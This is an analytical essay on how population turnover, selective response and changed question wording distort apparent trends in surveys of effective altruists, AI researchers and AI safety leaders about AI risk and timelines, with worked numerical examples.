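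Elsey and Moss give 2022 figures that allow the same calculation on a related measure, which causes each respondent rated highest. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, a category that includes AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear risk, compared with 26% of less engaged respondents. The gap is 21 points, and 0.11 × 21 is 2.3 points. If engagement had stayed at its 2019 level while each group answered as it did in 2022, the overall figure would have been 35.2% instead of 37.6%.

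A reader of the report asked whether engagement might be driving the trends. The team replied that they would expect it to raise support for the causes that highly engaged people prefer, but that ratings for AI rose among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents between 2019 and 2022. The changed mix of engagement therefore cannot explain the whole rise.

It seems to explain even less of the rise after 2022. In the 2024 wave, 42.4% of highly engaged respondents and 11.7% of the others said that their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important cause. The figure for all respondents was 28.7%, which implies that about 55% of them were highly engaged, the same share as in 2022. The answers about charitable giving also imply 55%.

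At least one other change in the mix of respondents probably held down AI's average rating. Respondents' average age rose from 30.6 in 2022 to 32.4 in 2024, and in the 2022 data older respondents gave lower ratings to the group of longtermist causes that includes AI. Adjusting for age might make the rise in AI's rating slightly larger.

People join, leave and move between the engagement groups, so a rise in support within both groups does not by itself show that members changed their minds. The example below is an invented community of 100 people, all of whom answer the survey, with the engagement shares from 2019 and 2022. "Supporters" are those who call AI a top priority.

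| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 44 members, 22 supporters (50%) | 55 members, 33 supporters (60%) |
| Less engaged | 56 members, 14 supporters (25%) | 45 members, 18 supporters (40%) |
| Everyone | 36% | 51% |

Between the waves, 20 non-supporters leave, four of them highly engaged. Fifteen less engaged members, including 11 supporters, become highly engaged. Twenty newcomers arrive, all less engaged, and 15 of them support the cause. Support rises by ten points in one engagement group and 15 in the other, although nobody has changed their mind.

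An analyst who applied the formula to this community would attribute 2.2 points of the 15-point rise to the changed mix and 12.8 to changes within groups. The 12.8 points come entirely from people joining, leaving and becoming more engaged, so it would be wrong to call them persuasion.

Engagement is an awkward control because it may depend on which cause a person favours. One reader of the 2022 results argued that the scale rates people as more engaged if they work directly in EA, so people who care about global health and have careers outside the movement count as less engaged even if they are just as committed. The team agreed that engagement differs from commitment or impact, but added that people who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes, so the pattern doesn't depend only on self-reported engagement. This is evidence that more and less engaged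 people favour different causes, but it doesn't show whether involvement changes people's views or people with certain views become more involved.

### Explanations from events

The survey team has often linked changes in the ratings to world events. When discussing the 2024 results, it suggested that COVID-19 and plentiful EA funding had contributed to the peak in 2020. It thought the loss of money and activity around FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, might have contributed to the later divergence.

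The team also lists the war in Ukraine among the likely contributors to the 2020 peak, but Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month the 2022 wave opened, so the collapse can explain little of any fall between 2020 and 2022. Elsey and Moss had earlier offered the war and the pandemic as an explanation for a marked rise in ratings for nuclear security and biosecurity between 2020 and 2022, but the later analysis shows nuclear security falling over the same period. They were suitably cautious, noting that AI and several other causes had also risen and that the movement might have been promoting existential risks more generally.

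Even if an event's timing matches a change in the survey results, it could have caused the change through any of the four routes. According to Rethink Priorities, the share of respondents who rated biosecurity the top cause was 4% in 2018 and 2019 and 6% in 2020. The pandemic may have persuaded 2% of members. It could also have drawn new people into EA, or made those who already worried about pandemics more willing to fill in a survey.

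Departures after the FTX collapse could plausibly have raised AI's average rating. *Updates on community health survey results* describes a drop in satisfaction with the EA community after the collapse, although most people remained positive. In 2024, respondents who rated AI higher tended to be more satisfied. If dissatisfied members were more likely to leave or to ignore the survey, AI's average would have risen without any persuasion. However, respondents' expectations of still being involved in three years varied little with how they rated AI. This is weak counter-evidence, because people who had already left did not answer the survey.

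If changes in the averages matched the dates of events more closely, the evidence that an event affected the community would be stronger, but it still would not show how.

### When the questions change

AI has been on the list of causes in every wave since 2015, but the rest of the list has changed. In 2015 and 2017, respondents rated a general far-future category separate from AI, and some rating labels were worded slightly differently. In 2018, the team added separate entries for biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. Anyone who had used the AI rating to express a broader worry about human extinction could then use those entries instead. The team also changed the wording during the 2024 wave, adding a clarification after a reader complained that "mental health" might mean the mental health of EAs themselves.

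A bigger change affects the measurement of support for longtermist causes as a group. For 2022, the team averaged each person's 1-to-5 ratings for AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks into a longtermist score, and their ratings for global poverty and mental health into a neartermist score. In 2024 it dropped these scores and asked people to divide 100% of EA's resources among longtermist causes, near-term causes that help humans, near-term causes that help animals, and everything else. The team warns against treating the new categories as direct replacements for the old scores. People can raise their ratings for both longtermist and neartermist causes, but they can give one category a larger share of resources only by giving less to another.

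The budget shares in the 2023–24 supplementary survey cannot be soundly compared with those from 2024. The supplementary survey had about a third as many respondents and offered six narrower categories, and people may divide a budget differently when they see two boxes for existential risk instead of one for longtermism. Its respondents gave an average of 23.2% of resources to AI and 16.0% to other existential risks, or 39.2% together, while the longtermist category got 35.0% in 2024. That difference is not good evidence that support fell, and AI's 1-to-5 rating was higher in 2024 than in 2022.

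Surveys of supposedly the same movement can also differ in their questions and respondents. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause. They generally saw AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. Moss objected that in the much larger EA Survey, AI was well ahead of animal welfare, and that highly engaged respondents put it ahead of global poverty too. The smaller survey's organisers replied that they had recruited different people and had asked how promising each cause was, whereas the EA Survey asks how much priority it should get. If the two surveys had been successive waves of one series, the gap between their results would have looked like a large change of opinion.

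## The AI Impacts surveys: new samples of researchers, new forecasts

Unlike Rethink Priorities, AI Impacts has a list of the people it wants to survey. For each wave of ESPAI, the list consists of everyone who published at certain leading AI venues the year before.

However, each wave uses a new list. The 2022 wave went to people who had published in 2021, and the 2023 wave to people who had published in 2022. A researcher who published in 2021 but not in 2022 therefore left ESPAI's population, even if they still worked on AI and had only had a paper rejected. A doctoral student whose first paper came out in 2022 joined it.

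The 2016 wave had 352 respondents. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second wave as a rerun of the first, with authors from the same two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The second wave had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%. The 2023 wave, which added four venues, had 2,778 respondents, or 15% of those with working email addresses. Results from the 2024 wave do not appear to be out yet.

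| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |

HLMI is high-level machine intelligence, and an extremely bad outcome means something like human extinction. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is very close to the definition of HLMI, yet in 2023 the forecast dates for the two were 69 years apart. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 wave. Seven quoted at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the earlier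 date, the one for HLMI.

The newest of these answers are from October 2023, so they are a poor guide to what experts think today. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that the median date for general AI on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

The median stayed at 5%, but the mean rose and then fell back, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. A median can stay the same while the answers on either side of it change, especially when many people answer in round numbers, so the steady 5% does not show that researchers' views on the danger stayed the same.

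### How separate forecasts become one date

The forecasts of 2060 and 2047 are the years in which respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%. People often call them median dates, which wrongly suggests that the middle respondent named them. To calculate them, AI Impacts asks half the respondents how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability of HLMI by any year, and then averages everyone's probabilities year by year.

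Suppose one researcher's curve shows an 80% chance of HLMI by 2047 and another's shows 20%. Their average is 50%, so the published date for the pair would be 2047, although one expects HLMI well before then and the other well after.

AI Impacts could have combined the curves differently, for example by taking the median probability in each year, and Adamczewski is unsure which method is best. The mean makes it easier to trace where a change came from. The height of the average curve in a given year is a simple average over respondents, so the identity that splits a change between stayers, entrants and leavers applies to that height, though not to the date at which the curve crosses 50%.

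The two waves therefore need to be compared for the same calendar year. In the published figures, the 2022 curve reaches 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points passes through 33% in 2047. The true value is probably a little higher, because such curves tend to climb faster at first. The 2023 curve, for instance, reached 20% in 2031, where a straight line would give 18%. The entries marked "about" below are estimates of this kind.

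| Average probability of HLMI by | 2022 wave | 2023 wave | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | about 15% | about 5 |
| 2047 | about 35% | 50% | about 15 |
| 2060 | 50% | about 57% | about 7 |

A shift of 13 years and a rise of 5 to 15 points describe the same change, though the shift sounds more dramatic. The 2022 curve climbs by only about one point a year around 2047, so a moderate rise in the average probability moves the crossing date by many years.

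### How many of the researchers were new

In a population of constant size, 15% turnover could produce a 15-point rise without anyone who stayed changing their forecast. Turnover in ESPAI's population was far higher. In 2022 the team wrote to about 4,271 authors, a random half of those available, because another survey was using the other half. The full list therefore had roughly 8,500 people, and the 2023 list had 20,066. Even if everyone on the first list had published again, 57% of the second list would have been new.

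The respondents overlapped even less. At most 738 of the 2,778 people who answered in 2023 had also answered in 2022, so at least 73% had not.

Much of the growth came from the added venues, and AI Impacts checked whether they had affected the results. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their forecasts were very similar to the rest. The dates for HLMI differed by a quarter of a year. The gap for full automation of labour was larger, at 6.3 years, but still small compared with the 48-year shift in that forecast. The paper describes the comparison in two ways, as old venues against new ones and as old venues against the whole sample. Either way, leaving out the added venues would have moved the 2047 date by about three months at most.

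That is good evidence that the wider list did not cause the 13-year shift. But the researchers who publish at NeurIPS and ICML also change from year to year, and the check cannot detect the effect of this turnover because it compares two groups that both answered in 2023.

Publication records suggest that this yearly turnover is high. *Analysis of Computer Science Communities Based on DBLP* (2010) classed an average of 60% of ICML's authors as newcomers and 52% as leavers. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found that only 16% of authors at a Brazilian AI conference returned the following year. Over a longer period, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) tracked computer scientists who post papers on a preprint site. More than half of those active in 2021 posted nothing in 2025, and about two-thirds of those active in 2025 were new.

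None of these populations matches ESPAI's. The ICML figures are old and probably include researchers who moved to NeurIPS among those who left. The Brazilian conference is much smaller. Even so, turnover at NeurIPS and ICML could be considerably lower than these figures and still exceed 15%.

### Worst cases and plausible cases

Given the venue check, it is reasonable to ignore the added venues and treat 35% and 50% as the averages for NeurIPS and ICML authors in the two waves. If, in line with the old ICML figures, half of the first group were missing from the second and 60% of the second group were new, how much could the stayers' average probability of HLMI by 2047 have changed?

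Without further assumptions, the stayers could have averaged anything from 0% to 70% in 2022 and anything from 0% to 100% in 2023. The extreme cases require entrants or leavers with implausibly lopsided views, so it is more useful to ask how different these groups would need to be from stayers to explain the whole rise.

If leavers had held the same views as stayers, entrants would have had to average 25 points more than stayers in 2023. If both groups contributed, it would have been enough for entrants to average about 14 points above the stayers and leavers about 14 points below. Smaller gaps would mean that the stayers' average also rose:

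| Largest gap allowed between stayers and either other group | Possible change in stayers' average, in points |
|---|---|
| No limit | −70 to +100 |
| 10 points | +4 to +26 |
| 5 points | +9.5 to +20.5 |
| No gap | +15 |

A gap of 14 points would be surprisingly large. Of the background characteristics that AI Impacts examined, region of undergraduate study made the clearest difference to HLMI forecasts. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, which corresponds to a difference of perhaps ten points in the probability of HLMI by 2047. Two groups that differ only in when they published would probably differ by less. Forecasts in 2023 also did not vary significantly with years in the field.

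People also have less reason to enter or leave this population because of their opinions. Someone who stops caring about AI risk may well drift away from effective altruism, but a researcher who doubts that HLMI is near can go on publishing at NeurIPS. The excitement over ChatGPT cannot have drawn many of the new authors into the field, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and the 2023 list was made up of people who had published in 2022. The excitement could still have changed their forecasts.

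A change in the regional mix cannot explain the shift. About 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 and gave their region had studied in Asia. The groups' forecasts were 11 years apart, so a ten-point increase in that share would make the combined date only about a year earlier.

The 50% date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 waves, although many more authors must have come and gone in those six years than in the 16 months or less before the next wave. If new authors regularly brought much earlier forecasts, we would expect a bigger move over the longer period. The forecasts of authors who stayed may have become later at the same time and offset the change, but that would be quite a coincidence.

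Chance is not a good explanation either. AI Impacts tested the answers of respondents asked directly for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI. With the most extreme answers trimmed, the average was 12.5 years earlier in 2023 (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). The test treats the waves as two separate groups, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

Turnover probably accounts for a minor part of the 13-year shift, and researchers who were eligible both times probably brought their forecasts forward too. This assumes that entrants and leavers were fairly similar to stayers, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it for these waves. Nobody knows how many individuals revised their forecasts in either direction. A 2019 follow-up of the 2016 respondents, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), could match only 49 people to their earlier answers and took place before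 the shift.

### What near-identical questions guarantee

AI Impacts says that because its questions have stayed almost entirely the same, it "can accurately report changes over time". Consistent wording is valuable because small differences in a question have large effects. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for set years put the 50% date for HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for set probabilities put it 17 years away. If AI Impacts had used only the first version in 2022 and only the second in 2023, the forecasts could have shifted a lot even if researchers' opinions had not changed.

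The surveys were not identical. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions changes to the order and flow of the questions. Adamczewski points out that the same words can also refer to different dates, since "within 20 years" meant by 2042 in one wave and by 2043 in the next. The fitted curves avoid this second problem because they give a probability for every calendar year.

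The claim is fair if it refers to the views of the population that AI Impacts surveys, provided that response was selective in the same way each time. It does not extend to individuals. The team is sometimes careful about this, as when it writes that "a similar participant pool" expected human-level performance sooner in 2023. Elsewhere it writes that between 2016 and 2022 researchers "seem to have become somewhat less optimistic" about AI's impact, which readers could easily take to mean that the same people changed their minds.

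AI Impacts has done more than most surveyors to find out who doesn't respond. For the 2023 wave, it checked 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Besides the lower response among women and people from Asia, it found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as people on the list overall. Most of the characteristics it checked had no significant association with HLMI forecasts.

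It also gives good reasons to doubt that people worried about extinction produced the 5% median. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them little or very little, the median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

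Measuring the trend, however, requires a similar mix of respondents in both waves, and AI Impacts describes a comparison with non-respondents only for 2023. The similar response rates are reassuring, but they don't show that the mix was similar.

A simple example shows roughly how much the mix of respondents would have had to change. If every researcher gave HLMI by 2047 either an 80% or a 20% chance, an average of 35% would mean that a quarter of respondents were in the first group, and an average of 50% would mean that half were. If nobody changed their forecast and both groups responded at the same rate in 2022, the first group would have had to respond at three times the rate of the second in 2023. None of the differences that AI Impacts measured between groups was that large. Selective response could have contributed to the shift, but it would be surprising if it had caused all of it.

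Dropout partway through the survey could have had more influence on the answers about extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts argues that dropout can hardly have affected the results, because 95% of the 2023 respondents finished the survey, but only 73% did in 2022. As a result, 559 of 738 respondents answered the question about long-run outcomes in 2022, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023.

If everyone who missed the question in 2022 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share who gave it at least 10% would have been 36% instead of 48%, and the reported fall to 38% in 2023 would vanish. The people who gave up probably didn't all hold that view, but unconcerned people quitting the survey in 2022 and finishing it in 2023 could explain some of the apparent fall in concern. The fall in the mean is harder to explain this way, because even if all the missing respondents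 had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023.

### A different list and an open question

A University College London survey seems at first to contradict ESPAI. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. Alignment and control came up in 4% of answers, but the team could put an answer into up to three categories, so some people may count towards both the 3% and the 4%.

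The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 5% or 10% chance of causing human extinction and still worry most about something more likely or more immediate. In 2023, ESPAI respondents rated how much concern 11 possible problems deserved, and their answers resembled those of the London survey. The spread of false information came first, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

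O'Donovan and colleagues object to ESPAI's approach in general, arguing that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it doesn't measure how seriously people take the risks they don't mention.

The London team also surveyed a different group, people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. This group included social scientists who study AI and researchers in other fields who apply it. The team wrote to 99,516 people and offered no payment, whereas ESPAI paid its 2023 respondents $50. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses it analysed came from about 4% of those invited, the rate AI Impacts quotes when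 comparing the two surveys.

The list, the payment and the question all changed between ESPAI and the London survey, so comparing the two reveals almost nothing about changes in opinion, even at the level of the whole field. Treating the London survey as the next wave of ESPAI could suggest that concern about extinction had collapsed within a year. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the London team, draws a contrasting conclusion from the same results and suggests that the language of existential risk has "caught on" and grown from a niche ideology into a more mainstream way to think about AI. That may be true, but the team asked its question only once, so it has no earlier figure to show growth.

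## Single polls of alignment researchers and AI safety leaders

Few ESPAI respondents specialise in safety, and the EA Survey mixes safety researchers with people who give to malaria charities. Much of the evidence about what people who work full-time on AI safety think therefore comes from one-off polls, and each poll's organiser chooses whom to invite and writes new questions.

### Whom the organisers asked, and what

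*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a May 2021 poll sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 answered. They included staff of OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked. The first question asked how likely it is that too little technical AI safety research will leave the future far less valuable than it might have been. The second asked how likely it is that the same outcome will result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

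In August 2020, another team wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. For the main question, respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios involving misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with what people want.

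The 50% figure assumes that an AI-caused catastrophe happens. The team also asked how likely such a catastrophe was, and the median answer was 10%. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 5%.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those emailed. Most of the people emailed had published at a large machine-learning conference, and only 9.3% of respondents worked on AI safety. Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, but did not ask for a probability of catastrophe. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

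On that last statement, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, the academics 3.27 and the whole sample 3.13. If half the sample had worked on safety, the overall average would have been about 2.5 with each group's answers unchanged. A later survey that reached more safety researchers could therefore seem to show that AI experts had become much more worried.

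In summer 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, polled a panel of 14 named researchers and whoever chose to vote on the EA Forum. *what is the alignment community thinking* reports that the two groups disagreed about whether extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than extra work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum voters −1.2. A reader objected that about half the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, a much higher share than among alignment researchers in general. CaML accepted the criticism.

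The poll of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, took place in February 2026. The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%.

### A trend made from unrelated polls

Three of these polls produced an overall probability of disaster, so it is tempting to put them in order:

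| | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Safety and governance researchers | People working on long-term AI risk | Summit attendees |
| Published answers | 75 | 44 | 59 |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe due to AI | Future far worse than it could have been, from two AI-related causes | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause |
| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
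| Median | 10% | 20% and 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% | About 30% and 40% | 34% |

Concern seems to have changed very little between 2021 and 2026. The median either rose from 20% to 25% or fell from 30% to 25%, depending on which of Bensinger's questions is used for the comparison.

The questions describe different events. A future in which people live comfortably but achieve a small fraction of what was possible would count in Bensinger's poll, but it would count at the summit only if people had also permanently lost control. The summit question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that wiped out humanity would count there but not in Bensinger's poll.

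Estimates also depend on the deadline in the question. When the 2020 team asked about catastrophe within 50 years instead of at any time, the median fell from 10% to 5% and the mean from 23% to 12%. If a deadline of 2100 had lowered the estimates of Bensinger's respondents by a third, their median on the second question would have been about 20%, and the summit's 25% would look like a rise instead of a fall.

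Even respondents to the same poll understood the question in different ways. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% to the second question but wrote that, on the most plausible narrow reading, the answer would be more like 15%. That 35-point difference is seven times the gap between the 2021 and 2026 medians. At the summit, some attendees didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

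The two groups of respondents also differed. Bensinger wrote mainly to researchers at a handful of organisations, whereas the summit's organisers invited people they regarded as leaders and key thinkers. Nobody has published how many people answered both polls. Since Bensinger had 44 respondents, at least 15 of the summit's 59 were new, and very probably more. The 2021 poll can't be repeated with the same teams because the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024.

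*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much the choice of group can matter.

In that 2026 paper, the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from ESPAI about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023. The paper attributes the gap to self-selection, the different populations, changes in the wording and answer format, and the two years of AI progress in between. It is impossible to tell from the two medians how much each factor contributed.

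The summit answers had a standard deviation of 24 points, so even if the 59 respondents had been a random sample of safety leaders, their mean would have a margin of error of about six points. That is as large as the difference between the summit mean and the mean for Bensinger's second question.

The earlier pair of polls seems to show a large change. The median was 10% in August 2020 and 30% on Bensinger's second question nine months later, although both polls went to several of the same organisations. The 2020 question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made its median higher.

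Differences in who replied partly explain the 17-point gap between the two polls' means. Of the respondents who named their employer, 5 of 27 worked at MIRI in Bensinger's poll, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 poll. MIRI staff averaged 80% on Bensinger's second question, while people from the other named organisations averaged 28%. Reducing MIRI's share from 19% to 2% would have lowered the average by about eight points, roughly half the gap. The answer format may also have contributed. Bensinger let people write in any number, while the 2020 poll offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

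Bensinger also compared the results with a 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to the first question. In the 2021 poll, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did so. Bensinger thought this at least partly reflected shifts in the field since 2017, but acknowledged that it also cast doubt on the original prediction. The prediction may already have been too high in 2017, and without a poll from that year there is no way to tell how much of the shortfall this explains.

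Similar results from different polls are also weak evidence that views stayed the same. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found that about 125 alignment researchers generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment. Two years later, only 3 of 73 voters in CaML's forum poll agreed that work on s-risks was on track. Both groups were pessimistic, but the second was judging a much smaller field, and many of its members may never have done alignment research.

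### How many people are new

Even a perfectly repeated poll of the field would now reach many people who were not in it in 2021. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same analyst estimated 400 for 2022.

If a field grows from N1 to N2 people, at most N1 of the later group can have been there at the start. The share of entrants is therefore at least

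1 − N1/N2

When a field doubles, at least half of its members are new. Growth from 400 to 1,100 members means that at least 64% are new, or 71% if a fifth of the original 400 left. That many newcomers could by themselves account for any plausible shift in the field's average opinion.

The 64% is imprecise because the two totals come from different counts. The 2025 count covers more organisations, and some of the people it added had probably been working on safety for years. If the true total for 2022 was 600, the minimum share of entrants falls to 45%.

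The newer data on technical staff cover the whole period with one method and show growth of 21% a year. At that rate, the technical workforce would have grown about two and a half times between Bensinger's poll and the summit, so about 60% of it would be new. This may be an underestimate, because the analyst assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, which inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower than it was. For example, the analyst counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010.

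These figures describe the field rather than the summit's guests. People usually need some years to become leaders, so the share of newcomers among the 59 could be much lower than 60%.

### The dispute over the summit poll

The summit's organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into addressing particular dangers. The clearest result was that 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power. Opinion leaned slightly towards fewer resources for work on takeover by misaligned AI.

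When the organisers published the results online, a critic objected that they had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views. Prominent members of that cluster had written memos urging more work on AI-enabled takeover, and the organisers had put those memos on the event's reading list. They had then polled the attendees and presented the answers as the views of leaders across AI safety. The critic guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on the subject.

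Another commenter listed other schools of thought, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, but was more worried that a gathering of this size mixes a few real leaders with many other people. An attendee estimated that about half of the listed schools had decent representation.

One of the organisers agreed that the group was selected, since the event was about existential risk, but said the critic had overstated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and some that the organisers had first highlighted got fewer votes than others. Many attendees would have thought about these questions well beforehand. The organiser also thought many had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data on this.

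Field's survey offers some support for the organiser. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading a short passage about AI, and their answers changed too little to show a clear effect. But most participants were not safety researchers, and a passage in a questionnaire probably influences people less than a memo from a respected colleague. If the organisers recorded when each person answered, they could compare early and late responses, though the two groups may differ for other reasons.

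The objection about invitations is harder to answer, because the poll has no data on people who were not invited. Changes in who is invited would also complicate comparisons if the summit poll were repeated. If the next summit had a broader guest list, support for work on AI-enabled takeover could fall without any of the original attendees changing their minds.

### Spread and reasons

A single poll is a good way to find out what a particular group thought at a particular time, especially if the organisers publish more than an average. The middle half of the summit's risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Describing safety leaders as believing in a 25% risk leaves out this spread.

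Several of Bensinger's respondents wrote that they gave a higher probability to the second question than to the first because they feared that researchers might solve the technical problems and AI companies might then ignore the solutions. In their view, more technical research would remove only part of the danger, which readers could not have learned from the two medians alone.

Comments can also expose misunderstandings. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) carried CaML's forum poll. In the comments, one reader took a statement that animal suffering "will not persist" to mean that it would fall to zero, and an organiser replied that this was not the intended meaning. Another voter changed an answer after a comment clarified what the organisers meant.

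Comparing answers between groups of respondents can be just as informative. The summit's organisers asked when attendees expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who gave even odds of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

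## Asking when people joined: what entry year and tenure recover

Organisers who can't link people's answers across waves can still ask each respondent when they joined. The question takes a few seconds to answer and works in an anonymous survey, and the EA Survey already includes it. The answer gives each respondent's entry cohort (the people who joined in the same year) and tenure (the time they have spent in the community). Organisers can then separate newcomers from longer-standing members, but people who have left never see the question.

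### What joining dates add to the algebra

Joining dates supply one of the three terms in the identity that splits a change in the average between stayers, entrants and leavers. Assume again that everyone in the community answers. With joining dates from the second wave, an analyst can sort respondents into those who joined after the first wave and those who were already members. That gives the entrants' share e, their average N and the stayers' average S2, and so the whole entry term, e(N − S2). The rest of the change is

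S2 − M1 = (S2 − S1) + x(S1 − L)

The analyst can calculate the left-hand side. On the right, the stayers' change of mind and the effect of selective departure are still added together. In the three communities where support rose from 40% to 60%, the split looks like this:

| In points | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry term (now known) | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Remainder, S2 − M1 (now known) | +20 | +10 | 0 |
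| Stayers' change (still unknown) | +20 | 0 | −10 |
| Exit term (still unknown) | 0 | +10 | +10 |

This is useful because an analyst could not distinguish the three worlds from the two averages alone. In World C, the analyst would now know that the earlier members are no keener on the cause than the whole community used to be, and would have no reason to claim that members had been persuaded.

The remainder can still be misleading. In World B it is +10 because less supportive members left, but it would also be +10 if people had left at random and support among those who stayed had risen from 40% to 50%. In World C it is zero, which looks like stability, although support among those who stayed fell by ten points.

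Joining dates also narrow the possible range of the stayers' change in support. When half the members left and the analyst had only the two averages, that change could have been anywhere from −60 to +100 points. In World B, the analyst now knows that 50% of stayers support the cause at the second wave. Their earlier support could still have been anywhere from 0% to 80%, so the change lies between −30 and +50 points. If leavers were no more supportive than stayers at the first wave, the change lies between −30 and +10.

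Even these ranges require knowing how many people left. If the community had n1 members at the first wave and n2 at the second, the share who left is

x = 1 − (1 − e)n2/n1

When the community's size is constant, x equals e. If World B's community had instead doubled from 100 to 200 members, half the members at the second wave would still be new, but nobody would have left, and the whole +10 would come from persuasion. EA has no membership roll, so the ratio n2/n1 is a guess.

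Asking for joining dates at the first wave as well helps the analyst see when overall support has changed because one group left faster than another. Suppose the 100 members at the first wave are 50 veterans, of whom 20% support the cause, and 50 recent recruits, of whom 60% do. Then 40 veterans and 20 recruits leave for reasons unrelated to the cause. The 40 people who remain are 10 veterans, including two supporters, and 30 recruits, including 18 supporters, so support among these earlier members has risen from 40% to 50%. With joining dates from both waves, the analyst can see that support stayed at 20% among veterans and 60% among recruits, and that veterans left faster. If people within each group had left because of their views, the group averages would have changed too, and the analyst could not have distinguished this from persuasion.

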